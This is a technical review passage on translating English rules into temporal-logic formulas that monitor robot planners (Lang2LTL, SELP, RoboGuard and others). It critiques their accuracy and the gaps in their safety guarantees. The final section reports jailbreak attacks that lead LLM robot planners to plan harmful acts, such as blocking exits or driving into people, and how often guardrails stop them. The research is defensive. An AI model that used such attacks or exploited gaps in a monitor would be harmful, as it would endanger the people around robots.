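In step 3, the model chooses among at most ten operators and five placeholders in any city. Its input never includes place names such as "walmart", so a new city requires a different database but no retraining. Lang2LTL translated 82% of commands correctly across 21 cities that were new to it.

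Placeholders don't help with a new sentence structure, because the model still has to translate the skeleton. Liu and colleagues trained it on 47 skeletons built from 15 mission patterns. Accuracy dropped when they withheld some skeletons from training, and dropped further when they withheld whole patterns. In a demonstration on a Spot robot, the system handled "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but failed on "visit counter at least six times". It also failed on a command to visit the office after any visit to the elevator, which has the same form as the household rule about the hallway and the statue. The fine-tuned models' most common error was producing a valid LTL formula that matched no known pattern, which a syntax checker would accept.

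The 82% also somewhat overstates how well Lang2LTL handles names. GPT-4 wrote the test phrases from the same database entries that the software later searched, and it often kept most of the name, as in "Seoul Tofu House" for "Seoul Tofu House & Korean BBQ". On commands that crowd workers had written for an earlier system, accuracy was 49%. If a city has two indistinguishable branches of Starbucks, Lang2LTL picks one at random. That may not matter for an errand, but a ban on Starbucks would cover only one of the branches.

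### Scoring names and structure separately

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents VLTL-Bench, a set of test sentences that separates these sources of error. Each sentence comes with the right answer for every stage of translation. The team built the sentences by filling 43 templates with actions and objects from three invented settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a city with traffic lights. The wording is deliberately indirect. In the warehouse, a bench may appear as a "long chair" and a wine glass as a "glass for alcoholic beverage".

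| Best score at each stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (overlap with the right answer) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating the skeleton | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding a single proposition | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding every proposition in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All stages together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

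Earlier papers often reported accuracies above 90%. According to English and colleagues, those figures mostly correspond to the second row of the table, because the older test sets either scored formulas with placeholders still in them or supplied the right grounding in advance. The perfect scores in that row are also weak evidence of performance on new structures, since all the sentences come from the same 43 templates.

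The bottom two rows are inconsistent. A formula with a wrong proposition is wrong, so at most about 13% of the warehouse translations can be fully correct. The 46.2% matches the score on a separate test, which a formula passes if one example run satisfies it and another violates it. A formula about the wrong object can pass that test by luck, so the true figure for the warehouse is probably much closer to 13%.

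The grounding scores come from small models (GPT-4.1 mini was the newest), and current models would surely do better on wine glasses. The search-and-rescue set has an ambiguity that is less about vocabulary. Its robot has an action called "avoid", so "stay away from the active gas leak" could mean that action or a ban of the form $G\,\neg\text{at leak}$. If the writer meant a ban and the translator picks the action, the monitor has no ban to enforce.

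### A translator with a target accuracy

Lang2LTL returns a formula whether or not it is likely to be right. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the user sets a target translation success rate, say 95%, and the software requests help when its uncertainty is too high to meet that target.

The software builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it gives GPT-4o the sentence and the formula so far, and samples the next operator or proposition ten times. A symbol's frequency is the share of valid answers that match it. Because a model can repeat a wrong answer ten times, the software calibrates these frequencies with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses scores on past examples to set a threshold for new ones.

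Take $D = 200$ sentences whose correct formulas are known. For each one, find the lowest frequency that the right symbol received at any step, from either GPT-4o or a second model, and subtract it from 1. This gives 200 scores, with high scores for the sentences that a model found hard. The threshold $\bar q$ is the score at position

$$\lceil (D+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where $1-\alpha$ is the target. For 95% that is the 191st score. When the software translates a new sentence, it keeps every symbol whose frequency is at least $1-\bar q$. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the 200, its own score is equally likely to fall at any of the 201 possible ranks. The chance that it falls within the first 191 is 191/201, or just over 95%, and in that case the right symbol survives at every step.

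If only one symbol remains, the software uses it. If several remain, the software asks the second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps the symbols that pass for both models. If there are still several, the user chooses one, or halts the translation if none is right. The guarantee assumes that the user always chooses correctly. It also holds only on average over sentences, so long, awkward rules can fail more often than short ones.

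Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on unfamiliar tasks in which a robot relayed messages, talked with people or explored.

| Target | Delivery: correct | Delivery: user helped | Unfamiliar: correct | Unfamiliar: user helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

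The method performs as claimed on delivery tasks, and the second model saves the user much work. Without that model, 30% to 37% of formulas needed the user's help. The results on unfamiliar tasks are more worrying for anyone moving a robot to a new building. At the 99% target, more than 15% of translations failed, yet the software consulted the user on only 6%. It could not detect that the sentences had changed, because its threshold was still based on delivery tasks.

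A hospital could restore the guarantee by collecting a couple of hundred of its own rules with correct formulas. Experts would have to do the work that a translator is supposed to save, but only once. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a later method, combines conformal prediction with a check on the formula's meaning.

### The translators of 2026

In the most recent comparison, *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) tested two large cloud models alongside models small enough to run on a robot. Their own translator is a classifier with about 0.4 billion parameters that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. It answers questions such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and a program assembles the answers into a formula. For nested formulas, it instead picks one symbol for each open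 position. Both methods always produce valid LTL.

| Translator | Delivery robot | New formula structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| The classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best local language model, not fine-tuned | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

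The delivery sentences come from the ConformalNL2LTL data, and the translators received no fixed list of propositions for them. In the middle column, no test formula shares its arrangement of operators with any training formula. Even the strongest model there gets about one in four wrong, so new structures are still difficult, though less so than they were for Lang2LTL. Adding synthetic sentences with other structures to the original training data raised the classifier's score on these formulas from 44% to 66%.

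Scores are highest on the mine rover, where the engineers knew all 36 propositions and all 11 families of rules in advance. These include familiar safety rules, such as holding still when a person is nearby, $G(\text{person} \rightarrow \text{hold})$, and leaving to report when there is gas. An organisation that can list the propositions and rule families for its own site should expect results closer to those in this column than to those in the middle one.

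A translation counts as correct here if it is equivalent to a reference formula, but the reference can be a poor safety rule. The mine rover's pattern for "stay out of one place until you have been to another" uses a strong until, so even a perfect translation would require the rover to eventually visit the other place.

Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work underground without a network, and it takes about a second per command on a Raspberry Pi. Working offline and quickly matters for instructions that arrive during a mission, but an engineer can translate standing safety rules before the robot leaves, using the best model available.

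### Objects that are on no list

Most of these methods still require a map of the building with its contents labeled. LIMP, introduced in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), needs only a 3D scan and the camera images used to make it.

A language model first translates the instruction into LTL, with a description in place of each object name. "The yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove" becomes `yellow_cabinet::isabove(fridge::isnextto(stove))`. A vision-language model then finds every yellow cabinet, fridge and stove in the images, and software places them in the scan and discards the cabinets that fail the spatial test. The eight available tests include "between", "behind" and "left of". The software applies them from the origin of the scan, so a person standing across the room may mean a different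 cabinet when they say "left".

With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, LIMP produced correct plans for 79% of 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with ordering or avoidance. A planner that used the language model directly and one that wrote code each produced correct plans for 38%. But on 25 instructions with complicated wording and little temporal structure, the direct planner was correct on 96% and LIMP on 76%.

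Open-vocabulary grounding is riskier for prohibitions than for fetching tasks because its errors are harder to notice. If the vision model misses a toy that the robot should fetch, the task visibly fails, but if it misses an object that the robot should avoid, the map has no forbidden area there.

One of LIMP's printed examples also shows how a formula can be good enough for a planner and useless for a monitor. The robot has to carry a toy to a whiteboard and watch out for another robot. The translation is

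$$F(A \wedge F(B \wedge F(C \wedge \neg D \wedge F E)))$$

where $A$ is being near the toy, $B$ picking it up, $C$ being near the whiteboard, $D$ being near the other robot and $E$ putting the toy down. Taken literally, $\neg D$ applies only at one moment, when the robot is at the whiteboard. LIMP's planner treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for that whole leg of the journey, so the robot behaves better than the formula requires. A monitor compiled from the same formula would let it drive right up to the other machine on the way. The ban needs its own clause, $G\,\neg D$, but Quartey and colleagues note that their planner accepts only formulas that a finite run can settle, which excludes "never" rules of this kind.

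### Ten rules at once

A household or a ward has many rules, and the monitor joins them into one formula, which is right only if every part is. If a translator gets each rule right with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.2% on the mine rover, which gives a 75% chance that ten formulas are all correct. Its 74% score on new structures gives a 5% chance. For a 95% chance, the score would have to be 99.5%.

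Translation errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads "until" will probably misread it in every rule where it occurs. If each of ten rules has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all ten are correct could be between 50% (if no two errors coincide) and 95% (if they always do). Voting among several translations, which SELP uses, removes some random errors but not those the model makes every time.

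A conformal guarantee must also cover all the rules together. To guarantee 95% for ten rules without assuming independence, the user must set the target for each rule to 99.5%. With 200 calibration sentences, the threshold is then the worst score among them. If either model never proposed the right symbol at some step of even one of those sentences, that score is 1, so the threshold excludes nothing and the guarantee is uninformative.

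The damage also depends on whether the error makes the formula too strict or too loose. ConformalNL2LTL's most common mistake was a misplaced bracket. It translated "go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there" into a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. A monitor with that formula would be in a dead state before the robot moved, and the engineer would find the fault within minutes. If a translator instead drops the $G$ from $G\,\neg\text{lab}$, a robot that starts outside the lab permanently satisfies the rule at the first step. The monitor then never blocks anything, so nobody finds the fault until the robot is in the lab.

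### Whether a person would notice

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the formulas before the robot uses them, which helps a good deal if that person is competent. Suppose the translator gets 5% of rules wrong. Without a check, a set of ten rules is entirely correct about 60% of the time. If the checker misses 15% of the errors, which is the rate at which the researchers tested by Greenman and colleagues misread formulas, then 0.75% of rules remain wrong and the set is entirely correct about 93% of the time. If the checker misses half the errors, the set is entirely correct about 78% of the time.

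The second case is plausible. Greenman and colleagues distinguish slips from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas that repeatedly lead a person to the same wrong answer. A second reader will catch a colleague's slip but may well share the misconception. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at a research colloquium, and the rest of the audience, some of whom knew the logic, did not spot it. The 15% also comes from people who saw a formula on its own and had to say what it meant. The study did not test people who had the English rule alongside the formula, as a reviewer does. The rule might expose a mismatch, or it might lead the reviewer to read the intended meaning into a faulty formula.

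Reviewing the rules also takes time. When a second language model writes them on the spot, as in RoboGuard, an expert has little chance to read them before the robot acts.

LIMP is meant to work without the expert. A fixed program turns the steps of the automaton back into English, the user says what is wrong, and the language model writes a new formula. This suits mistakes about objects and order better than confusion between the two "until" operators, because "no bathroom until you have been to the bedroom" is a natural English version of both.

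Asking about a particular run avoids the problem. A homeowner can answer a question such as "The robot spends all day in the kitchen. Has it kept the rule?", and a yes rules out the strong until. Software can find such questions automatically by compiling two candidate formulas into automata and searching for a run on which they disagree. The choice of runs matters, though. In VLTL-Bench, checking warehouse formulas against one good run and one bad run accepted far more of them than could have been correct.

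## SELP: blocking unsafe actions while the plan is being generated

Safety Chip relies on an expert to check the formulas and on explanations to steer the planner away from a rejected action. Wu and colleagues at Purdue University designed SELP to work without either. SELP translates each rule into a formula many times and chooses one by vote. It then removes forbidden actions from the planner's options while the plan is being generated. Wu and colleagues also trained the planner on fast plans, because a safety formula doesn't prevent a robot from taking an unnecessarily long route.

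In the SELP paper's opening example, a drone must visit every room on two floors under five rules. One rule is not to visit the black room before the orange room. Another is that after the green room, the drone may visit the purple room or the blue room, but not both. GPT-4 plans the order yellow, red, green, purple, black, white, orange, blue, which breaks both rules. SELP's plan visits purple before green and orange before black, and satisfies all five rules.

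The formula printed with this example shows that a missing bracket can disable a rule. The green-room rule begins $G\,\text{green} \rightarrow \dots$, with no bracket after the $G$. By the usual conventions, the rule then restricts the drone only if it is in the green room at every step. The bracket was probably dropped in the figure, since SELP's translator uses a notation that needs no brackets.

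### Two hundred votes on one rule

A language model first explains the command and restates it in 20 ways. A second model then translates each restatement ten times, using placeholders for the names as in Lang2LTL. This model is a seven-billion-parameter version of Code Llama fine-tuned on 22,662 pairs of sentences and formulas. SELP groups the 200 resulting formulas by logical equivalence and uses one from the largest group. A vote on the text would count $G\neg\text{lab}$ and $\neg F\,\text{lab}$ separately, even though they express the same rule.

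The paper illustrates this with "Once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B." Most of the restatements shown keep the condition, and the translator produces $G(A \rightarrow X B)$ with an extra clause about leaving A. One restatement turns the sentence into an instruction to visit A and then B, which becomes $F(A \wedge F B)$. The vote discards this formula, which would require the robot to visit A in every task and allow it to go elsewhere before visiting B.

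Wu and colleagues argue that a translator which is right more than half the time can give high confidence through majority voting. If each of $n$ samples (for odd $n$) is independently right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the probability that a majority of the samples is correct is about 75% with $n = 11$ and over 99% with $n = 200$. SELP doesn't require a majority, because the correct formulas only have to form the largest group. If the wrong formulas are all different, a correct one with 30% of the votes still wins.

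The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. If a translator always gets the same 60% of rules right and always misreads the other 40% in the same way, voting leaves its accuracy at 60% however many samples it draws. Voting can even lower accuracy. If the translator gets a particular rule right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a vote over 11 samples is right only 25% of the time.

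SELP's own results suggest that both kinds of error occur.

| Translator | Outdoor navigation | Cleanup World | Drone | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, retrained | 94.0% | 88.0% | 10.8% | not tested |
| SELP without the vote | 92.7% | 91.0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| SELP with the vote | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 95.2% |

Voting removed about five in six errors on the drone commands and three in five on the tabletop commands, a large gain for a method that needs no human help. Some of the gain may come from the restatements, because Wu and colleagues don't say whether the version without voting also used them. With 200 votes, the drone score reached 98.0%. If every sample had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, 11 votes would have been enough to reach 99.9%, so in most of the remaining failures the translator probably produced a wrong formula more often than the right one.

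The drone and tabletop scores also come from test formulas that resemble the training formulas, because Wu and colleagues generated both in the same way. Lang2LTL's score of 10.8% is probably due to a lack of similar training data.

### Agreement among newer models

Better models don't necessarily fix shared errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, repeatedly asked models of different sizes the same trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but errors that recurred in every sample were about as common or slightly more common. Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared otherwise identical models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with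 reasoning on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the hard science questions tested.

The closest evidence for temporal logic comes from *SCP-NL2TL*, in which GPT-5.2 translated each sentence into signal temporal logic five times. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when the five formulas were not all equivalent, and 37.5% of the time when they were. Some of these errors are due to the benchmark, which pairs 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas. Even so, agreement is useful evidence that a formula is right, but far from proof.

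SELP's vote always produces a formula, even when the winning margin is small, whereas *SCP-NL2TL* can decline to answer. It has one model translate the formula back into English and another compare the result with the original sentence, then combines that score with the level of agreement. With a risk budget of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of the signal temporal logic sentences. It accepted none of the LTL sentences, because GPT-5.2 got more than half of them wrong. The budget limits the share of *all* sentences that are both accepted and wrong, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong, and this second figure matters more to someone installing a monitor.

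An easier improvement would be to take votes from unrelated models. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model repeated an error in every sample, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. But these were factual questions, and two models may misinterpret "until" in the same way more often than they make the same factual error about chemistry. Sundarsingh and colleagues also use a second model, but their software consults it only when the first is uncertain, so it can't catch the first model's confident mistakes.

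### Removing an action from the distribution

SELP compiles the formula into an automaton and checks each action as the planner writes it. The planner is a language model, which picks each word, or part of a word, at random, weighted by probability. In the paper's example, the rule forbids visiting landmark A before landmark B, and the planner has just written "Goto".

| Next landmark | Planner's probability | Automaton | Probability after rescaling |
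|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | dead | 0 |
| B | 0.19 | not dead | 0.76 |
| D | 0.04 | not dead | 0.16 |
| Others | 0.02 | not yet checked | 0.08 |

The planner picks A, and the automaton shows that this leads to a dead state. SELP sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25, so that they add up to 1 again. The planner then picks B, which the automaton accepts. If another choice had failed, SELP would have removed that one too. The result is the same as checking every action in advance and sampling from

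$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in \text{Permitted}} p(b)} \quad \text{for permitted } a, \qquad p'(a) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

but SELP only has to check the actions that the planner picks. In Wu and colleagues' released code, the decoder also stores the action names as a tree, so the planner can only write names from the list.

This stops the planner from picking the same forbidden action twice at one step, a problem that Safety Chip needs explanations to overcome. In a building with twelve rooms, the planner reaches a permitted action, if there is one, after at most eleven rejections, and each rejection requires a look-up instead of two queries to GPT-4. However, SELP needs control over the planner's probabilities, while Safety Chip needs only the planner's text, so an engineer can attach Safety Chip to a planner that a company offers only as an online service.

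Rescaling one step at a time also changes which plans the robot ends up with. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give an example with two acceptable outputs. The model starts towards the first 60% of the time and, without masking, would then finish it correctly 10% of the time. It starts towards the second 40% of the time but would then finish it correctly only 1% of the time. If the model generated outputs without masking and the unacceptable ones were discarded, the second would make up about 6% of the rest. With step-by-step masking, it makes up 40%. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), masking produces one string half the time, although discarding unacceptable outputs instead would give it a share of one in 17.

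The decoder therefore allows a robot's planner to begin a route that it is unlikely to finish safely on its own, as long as some safe ending exists. The decoder then steers the planner to a safe ending by rejecting unsafe actions one at a time. The resulting plan obeys the rules but may be clumsy.

Like Safety Chip's monitor, the decoder can run out of permitted actions, which leaves no probability to rescale. Suppose one rule requires the drone to go straight from the black room to the cyan room, and another requires it to go straight from the black room to the white room. The automaton lets the drone enter the black room and get stuck there, unless someone adds $G\neg(\text{cyan} \wedge \text{white})$ to the formula. Wu and colleagues suggest generating a new plan when SELP fails to find a safe one.

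### Tests with a drone and a robot arm

Wu and colleagues searched the automaton for action sequences that satisfied all the rules, simulated them, and kept the fastest as training plans. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 37,079 such plans for the drone and 29,037 for the arm. Each set covered at least a thousand layouts.

The drone visits rooms in a simulated building, and the tabletop arm moves coloured blocks from racks into boxes. Each task has one to five rules. Each robot had 500 test tasks, spread over 100 layouts that the planner had not seen in training. The formulas for these tasks are much harder than household rules like "no bathroom before the bedroom", and their automata average 354 states for the drone and 338 for the arm.

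| Planner | Drone: safety | Drone: completion | Drone: planning time | Tabletop: safety | Tabletop: completion | Tabletop: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 78.2% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 66.0% | 4.1 s |
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 79.6% | 1.0 s | 10.2% | 45.4% | 2.0 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 91.8% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 86.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
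| SELP | 95.2% | 100% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 99.4% | 7.6 s |

Wu and colleagues define safety more strictly than in Safety Chip's own tests, where an unfinished run could still be safe. They count a plan as safe only if it satisfies the whole command, including the task, and they count a timeout as unsafe. For example, the exhaustive search returns only plans that satisfy the formula, yet its safety rate on the tabletop is 74.0% because it ran out of time on the rest. Safety Chip's 84.4% therefore doesn't contradict the 100% that Yang and colleagues measured with expert-checked formulas.

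The completion rates show that SELP's main advantage over Safety Chip is finding a complete plan more often. On the drone tasks, SELP leads by 10.8 points, of which 8.2 come from tasks that Safety Chip never finished and 2.6 from finished plans that broke a rule. On the tabletop, unfinished tasks account for 13.2 of the 20.4 points. The planning times also favor SELP, although they compare a small fine-tuned model with repeated calls to GPT-4.

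SELP completed every drone task, but 4.8% of its plans broke a rule. The decoder cannot choose an action that breaks the formula, so the formulas were presumably wrong. The released code translates each rule separately and then joins the results. If each translation is right 98.0% of the time, and tasks with one, two, three, four and five rules are equally common, about 6% of tasks would have at least one mistranslated rule, which is close to the observed 4.8%. Purdue University's *Purdue CS researchers earn Best Paper Finalist at 2025 IEEE ICRA* (2025) describes SELP strictly enforcing a drone operator's order to avoid hazardous zones. That operator would still want someone to read the formula, because the order could be mistranslated.

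Wu and colleagues also report a 19.8% gain in efficiency over GPT-4, counting only safe plans. GPT-4 produced safe plans for just 37.6% of the drone tasks, probably the easier ones, so the true gain may be larger.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) criticises SELP for needing task-specific formal specifications and for its short, simulated tests. The first criticism is a little unfair, because SELP generates the specifications itself from English. The criticism of the tests is fair, because although Wu and colleagues also flew a real drone, all their measurements come from simulation. SELP also cannot revise a plan when something goes wrong during the flight. And because it advances the automaton only once per action, it can miss rooms the robot crosses on the way, a gap that Das and colleagues described.

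### Training on one robot and testing on another

Wu and colleagues removed parts of SELP to see how much each contributes. They also trained the planner on drone tasks and tested it on tabletop tasks, and vice versa.

| Version of the Llama 2 planner | Drone: safety | Drone: flight time | Tabletop: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no constraint | 5.2% | 788 steps | 3.0% |
| Constraint only | 77.8% | 968 steps | 81.4% |
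| Training only | 80.8% | 541 steps | 69.6% |
| Constraint, trained on the other robot | 86.6% | 701 steps | 87.2% |
| Constraint, trained on the same robot | 95.2% | 582 steps | 93.6% |

The second row is the most encouraging for anyone who wants a module that works without retraining. Llama 2 is a weak planner, and Kim and colleagues found that models with fewer than seven billion parameters often completed no household tasks safely, even with the rules in the prompt. With the constraint, Llama 2 produced safe plans about 80% of the time, but its routes were poor and it left 15% of the drone tasks unfinished.

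Adding the constraint to the trained planner lengthened the average drone flight by 7.6%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the altered probabilities. Part of the increase may arise because the average covers only safe plans, and the constraint led to safe plans for many more tasks, probably including harder ones with longer routes.

Training the planner on the other robot's tasks brought about half the safety gain of training it on tasks for the robot being tested (8.8 of 17.4 points for the drone, and 5.8 of 12.2 for the arm). Wu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason about temporal constraints transfers between domains. Some ability clearly does transfer, but it may be narrower than that, because both sets of tasks require the robot to work through a list of places or blocks in any order that satisfies a few rules. A planner could learn from either set to cover the whole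 list and stop.

The 86.6% and 87.2% also don't measure how safely the planner would behave in a new domain without the constraint, because Wu and colleagues switched only the planner's training. The automaton still came from a formula about the new robot's own rooms or blocks, and the decoder still removed every action that violated it. This would protect even a planner that had learned nothing about safety, as the untrained planner's 77.8% and 81.4% show. Wu and colleagues don't report testing the cross-trained planner without the constraint, which would be necessary to measure what it had learned.

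## RoboGuard: constraints written by a second language model

Safety Chip and SELP start from rules about specific objects and rooms, such as the bedside table or the black room, so someone has to write new rules when the robot moves to a new building. RoboGuard starts from three rules that would suit almost any building: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model works out what these rules forbid in the robot's current surroundings and writes the formulas.

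In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues test RoboGuard mainly as a defence against deliberate misuse. People can often word a harmful request so that a planner complies. The model that writes RoboGuard's formulas is not given the request, so its wording does not directly affect the formulas.

### From a map to formulas

This second model, GPT-4o in the experiments, is the system's "root of trust", the component on which the rest relies. Its prompt contains the general rules, the robot's commands, such as goto(region) and inspect(object), and a graph of regions and objects from the robot's mapping software. A link between two regions means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means that the robot can reach the object from that region.

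The model goes through the rules one by one and writes formulas for each, with a short reason for every formula. Software then joins them all with "and" into a single formula, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. In one printed example, the map includes three people, a drill, a doorway and a construction area, and two of the people are in a region called ground 21. These are some of the formulas:

| General rule | Formula | Reason given |
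|---|---|---|
| Do not harm anyone | $G\,\neg\text{goto(ground 21)}$ | The robot could collide with a person there |
| Do not harm anyone | $G\,\neg\text{inspect(drill 1)}$ | A drill is potentially harmful |
| Do not harm anyone | $G(\text{goto(doorway 1)} \rightarrow F\,\neg\text{goto(doorway 1)})$ | The robot should not block an exit |
| Respect privacy | $G\,\neg\text{inspect(person 1)}$ | Inspecting people violates their privacy |
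| Avoid hazardous areas | $G\,\neg\text{goto(construction 1)}$ | Construction zones are hazardous |

No engineer specified that a drill can be a weapon or that people need doorways to get out. The same three rules would produce different formulas in another building.

Some of these formulas don't match the reasons given for them. The last one bans "construction 1", but elsewhere in the example the region is called "construction area 1". If these are the same place, the formula bans a region that doesn't exist. This has no effect here because the third person is in the construction area and another formula keeps the robot away from that person. If that person left, the robot could enter the area. A simple program could catch such errors by comparing the names in each formula with those on the map.

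According to the model's explanation, the doorway formula requires the robot to leave the doorway immediately, but the formula is weaker than that because its propositions describe commands, not the robot's location. On a finite plan, the formula is true exactly when the last command is not goto(doorway 1). A robot that drives to the doorway and then answers a question satisfies the formula while still in the doorway.

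Banning goto(ground 21) leaves a similar gap. The inspect command also drives the robot to an object's region, so inspecting a chair in ground 21 would take the robot to the people there without using goto. The robot could also pass through ground 21 on its way elsewhere, which is the fault Das and colleagues describe. Safety Chip largely avoids both problems by tracking the robot's location.

### The check, line by line

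RoboGuard's checking algorithm takes $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ and the planner's proposed plan $p$, and has ten lines:

- **Lines 1 and 2** translate the plan into a formula, $\varphi_{\text{proposed}}$, and then into a sequence $w_1 w_2 \dots w_T$ with one command per step.
- **Line 3** compiles $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton with a transition function $\delta$ and a set $F$ of accepting states.
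- **Line 4** puts the automaton in its initial state.
- **Lines 5 and 6** read the commands in order, replacing the state $q$ with $\delta(q, w_i)$ each time.
- **Lines 7 and 8** return $\varphi_{\text{proposed}}$ if the final state is in $F$, so the robot may carry out the plan.
- **Lines 9 and 10** return $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ otherwise.

In the paper's example, the planner proposes going to ground 21 and exploring it. The first command puts the automaton in a dead state and the second leaves it there, so the algorithm returns $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ and the robot doesn't carry out the plan.

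Safety Chip checks each action as the planner proposes it, whereas RoboGuard checks the whole plan before the robot moves. This prevents the robot from starting a plan that becomes dangerous only at a later step.

Line 4 of the algorithm resets the automaton for each new plan, which discards the record of earlier actions. If the planner revises its plan halfway through an errand, an earlier visit to the bedroom no longer counts toward a rule such as "no bathroom before the bedroom", and a limit of three hallway visits starts again from zero. This matters little for RoboGuard's own formulas, most of which are plain bans, but an engineer who added rules about order would have to store the automaton state between plans.

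### How much of the user's wishes survives

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard ensures safety "while minimally violating user preferences". They base this on a method from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013). That method gives each formula a reward and, when the robot cannot satisfy them all, searches for the route with the highest total reward.

RoboGuard's algorithm accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, without searching for parts it could keep. Suppose someone asks the robot to inspect a plant, find a lost computer and then look around the construction area, and only the third errand breaks a rule. The 2013 method could treat the errands as three separate requests and keep the first two, but RoboGuard treats them as one request and rejects the whole plan. Rejecting the whole plan is the smallest possible change only if the request can't be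 divided.

After a rejection, the printed algorithm returns $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ rather than a plan. This formula describes every safe way to behave, including standing still, and the algorithm doesn't choose one. In practice, the planner can try again, but how much of the original request is kept then depends on the planner.

### The claim that the formulas are "co-safe"

The paper includes a theorem that this module always provides a plan that is safe according to $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The proof describes both formulas as "definitionally finite and thus co-safe" and relies on the 2013 method's guarantee.

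A co-safe property is the negation of a safety property. Every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which nothing can break it. "Eventually visit the statue" is co-safe, because the robot can't undo a visit. "Never go to ground 21" is a safety property but not co-safe, because however long the robot has stayed away, it could still go there on the next step. The doorway formula is not co-safe either, since on infinite traces it only requires that the robot do something other than goto(doorway 1) infinitely often. The finite length of the formulas doesn't make them co-safe.

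Reading the formulas as LTL on finite traces would restore the guarantee, because the plan is finite, but this requires an automaton built for that logic. RoboGuard uses a Büchi automaton, which is meant for infinite runs and accepts a run if it returns to an accepting state infinitely often. A finite plan can end in an accepting state without satisfying the formula, though this doesn't happen with plain bans. If the map has two doorways with a formula for each, the automaton from one standard construction accepts the plan "go to doorway 2, go to doorway 1", even though the plan leaves the robot in a doorway.

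RoboGuard's guarantee, like Safety Chip's, depends on the quality of the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to formulas that the model omitted or wrote incorrectly.

### Tests with harmful requests

The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone or driving into a person. They tried each version on maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, for a total of 210 trials per attack method. The maps came from real places, with regions and objects added or removed at random. The planner was SPINE, which is based on GPT-4o.

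| Request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simple attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that sees RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the formulas | not tested | 3.8% |
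| The same, with access to both | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly all plain requests even without RoboGuard, so RoboGuard mainly helped against attacks. An attacker with full access succeeded about twice as often as one who had prepared without RoboGuard, but only in about one in 19 attempts. The paper's conclusion gives a rate "under 3%—even in adversarial settings", but that figure excludes the two strongest attackers.

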